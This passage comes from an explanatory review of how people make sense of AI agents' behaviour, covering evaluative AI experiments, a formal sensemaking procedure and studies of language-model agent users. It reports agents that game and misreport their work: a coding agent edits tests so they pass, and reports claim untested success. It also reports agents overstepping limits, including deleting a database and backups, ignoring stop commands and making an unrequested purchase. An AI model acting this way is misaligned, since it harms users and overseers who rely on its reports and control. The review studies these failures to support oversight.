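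None of the experiments with explanations directly tested whether they help people give up a wrong frame about an agent. The physicians' figures include a first answer but not the reasoning behind it. Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs before and after, but about apartments, not the AI's behaviour. Singh and colleagues measured whether people found the cause of a failure they already knew about. A direct test would record what people believe about an agent, let it surprise them, give some of them an explanation, and track their predictions and the accounts they consider. It would also need trials in which the first frame was sound, because otherwise an explanation that made people drop every frame at the first surprise would look like a success.

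## What would a system built to support sensemaking do?

A system built to support sensemaking would help people test their own explanations of an event, whereas most decision aids give them an answer to accept or reject. Designers of visual analytics software, which combines interactive charts with machine learning, have drawn on the data-frame theory for some time. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) concludes from the theory that such software should encourage analysts to question their data and make reframing easier. For decisions made with AI, the most developed proposal is evaluative AI.

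### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence, though none of them had to do the extra work Prudence's help involves. Miller thinks current AI tools behave like Bluster.

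Suppose a doctor is examining a mark on a patient's back. A conventional tool diagnoses basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and explains why. It may also explain why the mark isn't melanoma, but it leaves out the evidence against its own diagnosis and for the alternatives. Miller's design narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

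The design follows *abductive reasoning*, which the philosopher Charles Peirce described as forming hypotheses to explain a surprising observation and judging how plausible they are. The person adopts the hypothesis that fits best and may start again when new evidence appears. Miller treats a frame as a more general kind of hypothesis and uses the data-frame theory to describe how experts reason this way.

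A doctor using a conventional diagnostic AI has to make sense of both the patient's symptoms and the AI's answer. Explanations of the AI help mainly with its answer, while evaluative AI is meant to help with the symptoms. When an automated agent surprises its operator, the operator has to make sense of the agent's behaviour as the doctor does of the symptoms, and so needs evidence for and against several possible explanations.

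Miller also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on one explanation did poorly, but those who stayed open to all the options did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for showing people evidence that contradicts their current frame, but a weaker one for giving them a long list of alternatives.

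### Does it improve decisions?

Four online experiments, all with laypeople, have compared evaluative AI with recommendations. *From Evidence to Decision* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) asked 302 people whether houses had a low, medium or high price. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) had 375 people estimate how likely someone was to earn more than the median income. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) showed 275 people the track of a suspicious vessel and asked where it was going and whether to send the coast guard. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme.

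| Experiment | Accuracy with evaluative AI | Time with evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Better than with a recommendation | No reliable difference |
| Kornowicz | No reliable difference | 52 seconds per estimate, against 41 with a bare recommendation |
| Alshehri and colleagues | Better in some cases, worse in others | Shorter than with recommendations that gave probabilities |
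| Benk and Miller | No reliable difference | 49 seconds per decision, against 29 with a bare recommendation |

The result for houses was the most favourable to evaluative AI. The AI was wrong on half of the houses, and people who saw its recommendation gave the same wrong answer 74 per cent of the time. With evaluative AI, this fell to 53 per cent. But people also departed from the AI's right answers more often, in 24 per cent of cases compared with 18. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, evaluative AI would lead people away from more right answers than wrong ones.

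Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence in a follow-up study chose medium, but the actual price was high. The evidence came from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so withholding the recommendation did not remove the model's mistake.

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that evaluative AI improves decisions in complex cases, but their results don't fully support this. People predicted the vessel's destination better with evaluative AI than with a bare recommendation in three of the four complex cases, but worse in the fourth and in both simple cases. Evaluative AI was reliably better than a recommendation with probabilities in only one of the six cases. Results for the decision to send the coast guard were mixed, and participants found the bare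 recommendation's explanations more satisfying.

In Kornowicz's experiment, people had to click buttons to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 people with evaluative AI opened it in every round. The evaluative AI group made the least accurate estimates, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. They did not report more mental effort than the others. When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned an average of three characteristics, such as age or education, while people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. So the evidence may have replaced some of people's own thinking, which is the opposite of what Miller intended.

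Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how much evidence people demand. They measured this with a standard formula:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a standard score. A resulting score of zero is neutral, and a positive one means that people are reluctant to accept a theme. People without AI had an estimated score of 1.16. Recommendations alone lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evaluative AI lowered it by 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance.

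Benk and Miller call the effect of recommendations a "hidden bias", but people without AI were so cautious that a lower score was closer to neutral. Accepting themes more readily is a fault only if false alarms matter more than missed themes, as they would for a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong person.

Doctors' comments suggest that showing several options can also confuse people. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), some physicians saw several treatments to consider and others saw one recommended treatment. Six participants, five of whom had seen several options, described confusion or discomfort when the options diverged. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen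 a single recommendation. These are small numbers among the 158 who commented, but they suggest that a single answer can also lead someone to question a frame.

### Turning the theory into a procedure

Miller's proposal does not specify what a system should do as the evidence changes. Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025) answer this in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* with a formal version of the data-frame theory that treats data as evidence and frames as hypotheses.

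At time *t*, there is some raw information, *I*. An extraction function, *f*, picks the evidence out of it, and a retrieval function, *r*, uses the evidence to find a set of hypotheses:

E(t) = f(I) and H(t) = r(E(t))

Each hypothesis *h* then receives a score, s(E, h), between 0 and 1, for how well it explains the evidence. If the best score reaches an acceptance threshold, δ, the person adopts that hypothesis. If not, the person or the AI looks for more evidence, more hypotheses, or both to add. Either can change the evidence, the list of hypotheses or the scores.

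For example, Ruth has three frames for her coding agent. It might repair programs, might have judged the test outdated, or might do whatever makes tests pass. Zheng and colleagues don't prescribe a formula for the score, so this example uses Bayes' rule and treats the frames as equally likely at the start. A frame's score is the product of the probabilities of each item of evidence under that frame, divided by the sum of these products for all three frames. The probabilities are invented, and the threshold is 0.8.

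Each cell gives the probability of the new evidence if that frame is true, followed by the frame's score so far.

| New evidence | Repairs programs | Judged the test outdated | Does whatever makes tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed only the test | 5% → 0.05 | 50% → 0.48 | 50% → 0.48 |
| The shop's terms say "over €50" | 30% → 0.03 | 60% → 0.65 | 30% → 0.32 |
| The agent changes another test to expect €30 for two €10 items | 2% → 0.00 | 5% → 0.10 | 90% → 0.90 |

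After Ruth reads the shop's terms, the frame in which the agent judged the test outdated leads with 0.65, which is below the threshold, so she keeps looking. The €30 trial reverses the order. The outdated-test frame now has a product of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.015, while the frame in which the agent does whatever makes tests pass has 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.135. The remaining frame adds only 0.0003 to the total, so the leading frame scores 0.135 ÷ 0.1503, or about 0.90, and Ruth accepts it.

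The example also shows how relative scores can mislead. If Ruth had never thought of the third frame, the same evidence would have given the outdated-test frame a score of 0.98, well past the threshold, only because its one rival explained the evidence even less well. A system that scores hypotheses against each other should therefore also warn the user when all of them make the new evidence improbable, since that is a good reason to look for another. Here both remaining frames gave the €30 result a probability of 5 per cent or less.

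### A prototype for diagnosing skin cancer

Zheng and colleagues built a prototype that applies the procedure to magnified images of skin. An earlier tool, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), showed evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. The newer prototype also lets the doctor correct the evidence and see how the possible diagnoses change.

It uses a *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network that first identifies features doctors recognise, such as streaks and the pattern of pigment, and then bases its diagnosis on those features. A heatmap shows which part of the image led the model to each feature. A doctor who thinks the model has misread a feature can correct it. The doctor can also mark a suspicious area, and the system suggests what it might contain.

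The system proposes a set of diagnoses and updates it after each correction. In the published example, melanoma appears on the list only after the user has refined the evidence. Doctors can also add their own diagnoses. Under each diagnosis, the screen separates supporting from contradicting evidence, and uses different colours for evidence the doctor has confirmed and evidence that comes only from the AI. The paper reports no user study, but Zheng and colleagues planned to test the prototype with dermatologists.

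### What the procedure leaves out

The equations contain no anchors, so the first evidence a person sees counts for no more than the rest. In Ruth's example, the scores would be the same if she had seen the evidence in a different order. A real person who read the shop's terms first might have thought of the outdated-test frame at once and never run the trial. Zheng and colleagues expect doctors to anchor on particular features, but they deal with this in the screen design, not the equations.

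The extraction function also takes only raw information as input. To match the theory, it should depend on the current hypotheses too, since the student pilot over Ohio drew no conclusion from the trees until he doubted his frame. The procedure also leaves out acting on a situation to produce new information, which Ruth did with her trial.

The largest omission is that people defend a wrong frame by explaining evidence away. In the equations, a better hypothesis replaces a worse one as evidence accumulates. The prototype lets a doctor who is sure that a mark is harmless change a feature that suggests melanoma, and it then revises its diagnoses to match. The same control lets a careful doctor correct the model's error. A system could keep the original reading on the screen and ask why the doctor changed it, so that a colleague could see what the doctor had dismissed.

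In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose instead to base such systems on computational argumentation, which explicitly represents reasons and the objections to them. Such a system might be able to record a knowledge shield as a claim that someone else can dispute, but theirs is a position paper that sets out a research agenda.

### Making sense of a model, and writing down the story

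Unlike most of these systems, AIFinnity helps people understand AI models, specifically those that work with images and text. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues designed it using the framework they developed in *What Did My AI Learn?*, which describes how data scientists form mental models of what an AI has learned and treats this as sensemaking.

Ten data scientists thought aloud as they used AIFinnity to choose between image-captioning models. The researchers found that the tool's steps matched the way people thought, and that people could use it to find and check patterns in a model's behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study an agent before relying on it. But since all ten used the same tool, the study can't show that they understood the models better than they would have with a different tool.

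*Narrative Scaffolding* (Huang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) deals with people's tendency to forget how they reached a conclusion. It reports that 44 of the 48 data practitioners surveyed often left their reasoning undocumented. In the system it describes, analysts write their developing story in sentences, and the software produces matching charts. A timeline records their findings, a board tracks open questions, and analysts can start a separate branch when a second explanation appears.

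Twenty people used both this system and a more conventional AI assistant that responded to their requests. Huang and colleagues found that people using the system worked more efficiently, explored more widely, reflected more, and wrote more coherent and defensible stories. Six experts in reading charts also judged that the system's output fitted what the analysts had written. None of these measures shows whether a story was true. Someone who starts from a misleading anchor could use the same features to write a more coherent and defensible false story.

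### Which features help with which activity?

The six activities in the data-frame theory call for different kinds of help.

| Activity | Feature that might support it | Tested support |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating | Charts or evidence that match the user's current story | Some: people explored more widely with Narrative Scaffolding |
| Questioning | Evidence against the user's current hypothesis | Mixed: people copied fewer AI errors in two experiments, but often rejected more right answers |
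| Preserving | A record of dismissed evidence, with the reason and a way to check it | None |
| Comparing | Evidence for and against several hypotheses | Mixed: accuracy improved for house prices and some vessels, but not for incomes or word themes |
| Seeking | New hypotheses when the evidence changes or all the scores are poor | None |
| Reframing | A display that re-sorts old evidence under the new frame and asks whether the goal has changed | None |

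"None" means that none of these studies tested the feature separately, not that the feature failed. Even the tested features were parts of whole systems, so it is hard to tell which part helped. The gaps are in the activities that matter most after a serious surprise, when an operator has to resist explaining the surprise away or find a frame that wasn't on the list.

### What if the operator has only seconds?

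An operator with seconds to act can't read evidence for and against three hypotheses. Miller accepts this and recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. A system that recommends an action, like Miller's adviser Bluster, may be more useful when time is short.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI support under time pressure. Thirty-five clinicians listened to accounts of injured children, each about a minute and a half long, and had to decide whether the child needed blood or neurosurgery no later than 30 seconds after the account ended. One display organised the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. Another did the same and added a recommendation at the end. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendation as with no AI. With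 organised information alone they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

The recommendations arrived too late to explain all of this difference, although it seems to favour them. In a third of the cases with a correct recommendation, the clinician had finished before it appeared. In the other 203 cases, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times. Answers they settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the display without recommendations, even though the two displays worked the same way until then. The experiment also didn't test evaluative AI, since neither display set out evidence for and against competing explanations.

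Much of the work of comparing explanations can happen before the event. Designers can work out which explanations people are likely to confuse and find one fact that separates them. The warning that led an airline crew to suspect a fuel leak could have shown that the other tank was as full as at take-off, leaving the crew only one fact to read. Operators can also agree in advance on an action that is safe whichever explanation is true. The captain with the conflicting airspeed warnings did not need to settle on an explanation before flying by hand.

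Designers of software agents can often give people more time to understand what an agent has done. If Ruth's agent has to wait for approval before its changes reach the shop, she can take an hour to review a repair that took the agent a few minutes. This works only for actions that can wait, and an agent defending a network from an attack may have to act before anyone can review its decision.

After the event, an operator can use the agent's log to compare explanations properly and decide which earlier actions to check. Miller recommends recording the decision, the evidence for and against it, and which alternatives the person rejected and why. For example, a record of how a captain came to confuse two buttons may lead someone to move one of them.

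## How do people make sense of agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, uses tools its operator may know nothing about, and can take dozens of actions before anyone looks. The operator can read the log to find out what the agent did, but the agent also writes a short, fluent summary, which is much easier to read. Autopilots don't write summaries, and they have a fixed set of modes that pilots train to use. The systems that judged car prices and X-rays in experiments on explanations gave one answer at a time, which a person could accept or reject.

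Some findings about the older systems probably still apply, since people can miss an anomaly or explain it away whatever kind of machine produces it. But in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that research on automation surprise dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Anyone can now give an agent an open-ended task in ordinary language.

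Most researchers who study users of language-model agents record what people expected, misread or missed, without setting out to test the data-frame theory. Calling those expectations frames is an interpretation.

### The frames people bring

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each person thought aloud while using Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both of which can control a computer, to do two of these three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

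The agent's choice of tools surprised some participants. When Manus made slides by writing web-page code, one participant said, "I wasn't expecting it to make the slides all in HTML!" Another felt left out when Operator did something similar. Operator also repeatedly asked people to press a "Take Over" button so they could sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought this meant making the slides by hand and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me".

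On the data-frame theory, that participant saw the agent as a colleague, and so took its handing back the job to mean that it had given up. The frame needed only a small repair, such as a message saying that the agent needed a password and would then carry on. Other participants treated the agent as a tool that needs one instruction at a time, so they typed only the first step of their task, and the agent took it for the whole task. Some who began this way were pleased to find that the agent could do much more, and one came to treat it "as if it were an administrative assistant". This is the closest the study comes to showing someone reframe.

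People can also readily frame an agent as a search engine. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. He presumably expected a list, but the agent bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card.

People can also use different frames for a human and an AI doing the same job. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write two briefs for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI. The participants gave the colleague goals and room to explore. They gave the AI detailed steps and compulsory check-ins, because they expected it to follow instructions literally and keep going regardless. Nobody ran an agent, so the study doesn't show whether these expectations were right.

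These briefs suggest a complication for the theory. A user's frame can change what an agent does, whereas Joe's belief that he was on course had no effect on where the Ohio River was. Someone who expects a literal-minded tool writes rigid instructions, and an agent that follows them will look like one. The user may then never see the behaviour that would challenge the frame.

Frames also affect how people explain failures. Fourteen of Shome and colleagues' 31 participants had at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator generally froze without showing an error message, and many users blamed the website, the security settings on their own computer, or themselves. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing". *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) argues that users' mental models of language models can tolerate contradictory evidence,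 but some of Shome and colleagues' participants had not recognised that the agent was failing.

### Do users understand their agents?

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, 24.3 per cent said they partly did, and 0.9 per cent said they did not. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all.

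This gap doesn't prove that the survey respondents overrated themselves. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly, because respondents chose from fixed answers while interviewees spoke freely. An interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, which may reveal a lack of understanding that a fixed answer would hide.

The survey suggests that "full understanding" had limits, since 62.6 per cent of respondents had doubts about actions their agents claimed to be taking. At least 35 per cent must therefore have both claimed full understanding and reported such doubts. People could give both answers if they know what an agent usually does but not whether to believe a particular claim. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Others were unsure how their agents decided what to do or when to ask permission. This fits the idea that people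 rely on fragmentary mental models, but most theories would also predict that few people fully understand a complicated machine.

Another interviewee was using Codex, a coding agent, in a mode that required it to ask permission. The interviewee refused several requests and was surprised when the agent later stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee concluded that it had got around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that it could instead have found an acceptable way to do the task. Both explanations fit what the interviewee had seen, so the interviewee needed other data, such as a list of the commands the agent had run, to tell which was right.

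### Anomalies in a long record

Even when such a list exists, it may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

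The theory explains some of these mistakes better than others. One participant noticed an anomaly, that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but preserved the frame, saying "I'm just gonna trust it". The three users who overlooked the estimated price didn't notice an anomaly at all. Their frame may have given them no reason to look for an estimate, or they may have been short of time or attention. The study doesn't show which.

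In the second study, people used different summaries to judge finished answers. They caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The plausibility transition model would predict this, since a flowchart shows each step leading smoothly to the next and can leave out a wrong number the agent read along the way.

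The third study tested a new display that spelled out the requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the failed runs it examined contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure happened. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. The study examined agents, so it doesn't show whether a human reader would have done better.

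Many users don't try to read everything an agent produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent work. Afterwards many skimmed its output, assumed it had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which was Ruth's first mistake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1 per cent of respondents said that time, fatigue or too much information sometimes led them to read less of an agent's reasoning, or none.

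The choice of data therefore matters more when the log is long. A developer who suspects that an agent edits tests will search the log for test files, while one who trusts the agent may skim past them.

### What users cannot see or undo

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. Their definition of an agent includes voice assistants and companion chatbots, so many incidents did not involve an agent carrying out a long task. The user took part in each step in 453 incidents, and the agent led in the other 242. Five of the 12 kinds concern what people could not see, stop or undo.

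| Problem | User took part in each step | Agent led | Example with the agent leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | While an agent tidied a desktop, a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 | More than 170 apps went live with a check that let in the people it should have kept out |
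| The user sees the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 | An agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the agent fails | 25 | 17 | An agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 | 20 | An agent removed someone from a waiting list and could not restore their place |

An incident can appear in more than one row. The counts show which failures people reported, not how often they happen.

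These incidents show that reframing may achieve little once the agent has acted. The owner of the photographs could fully understand what the agent had done without getting the photographs back.

The incidents also show that "shaking the tree" for more data can be risky. The agent that removed someone from the waiting list was testing which actions a booking system allowed. An operator who tests an agent on real files or accounts could cause similar harm, so Ruth was wise to run her €30 trial in a spare copy of the shop.

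### Should people believe what an agent reports?

An agent's account of its work is another piece of data that users must decide how far to believe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in 11. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log, but the actions that are mentioned can become the reader's anchors.

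Some claims had no support in the log. One report read "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims were, because the judgments of the language model they used to check them often differed from a human reader's.

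They also asked whether reports describe the plan rather than the work, using this index:

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

R is the sequence of actions in the report, P is the plan and L is the log. C(R, P) is the share of the report's actions that appear in the same order in the plan, and C(R, L) is the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. If its report mentions all three actions, C(R, P) is 1 and C(R, L) is ⅔. The index is then ⅓, so the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

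Across 2,327 sessions, the index rose as agents departed further from their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards abandoned plans, but part of this result follows from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so a report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and the index cannot be above zero. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it looks, though possible drift should worry developers who treat a plan as a record of what the agent did.

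Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for false reports that developers had objected to. They found 16,118 problems of all kinds in 20,574 sessions, including some sessions from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. In 22.58 per cent of the problems, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems overall became less frequent. But the rise was not statistically reliable within code editors or command-line tools separately, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other. These figures exclude false reports that developers believed.

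Reasons are harder to check than actions, because a log records what an agent did but not why. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning diverged from the process that produced their answers, so visible reasoning is an incomplete record of what drives a model's behaviour. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents are wrong about their reasons 10 per cent of the time, then added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." The second remark casts doubt on the figure, because it would leave out any errors the developer didn't notice.

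An imperfect account can still be useful if it points to evidence that someone can check. If Ruth's agent reports that it changed the delivery file, she can look at the list of changed files. If it reports that every test passes, the log should show that it ran the tests after its last edit, and the tests should be unchanged. If it says that it edited a test because the test was out of date, the log can't confirm that reason. But if that were the reason, the agent would leave a correct test alone, and in Ruth's €30 trial it didn't.

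Software could do some of this checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest flagging any claim of success that no action in the log verified, but they did not test the idea with users.

A second agent's opinion is another kind of evidence. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the result more if they agree. But two agents can make the same mistake, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites reports that a checker with the same information as the first agent adds little. The second agent would be more useful if it checked the original files or websites itself.

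### When an update changes the agent

Ruth's experience with her agent could mislead her if an update changes how it behaves. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' answers from day to day and found shifts that lasted several days or more. The answers from Mistral's chatbot changed in the middle of the month, when its interface changed, and stayed different through the end of the month. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out. The chatbots were answering political questions, but an agent that depends on such a model could change in the same way.

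Users may have no way to find out that a model has changed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on mental-health chatbots, says that users typically have no real say in updates and no record of what changed. An announced change may be easier to deal with. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that a new model may prompt people to start exploring again. These people had chosen to switch, so they knew that their old experience might not apply. A silent update gives users no such reason to question a frame that has worked well.

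Updates also complicate the theory's claim that reframing can change what old data mean. If the agent has changed, the person may have interpreted the earlier observations correctly. If an update stopped Ruth's agent from editing tests, she would be wrong to conclude that she had misjudged it, or that its earlier repairs were sound. She needs a new frame for the updated agent, but the old frame still applies to those repairs.

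"They must have updated it" can also be a knowledge shield, because it can explain away almost any surprise. Ruth can test this explanation by saving her €30 trial and rerunning it whenever the agent surprises her. She should run the trial several times, since an agent may respond differently to the same request even when nobody has updated it.
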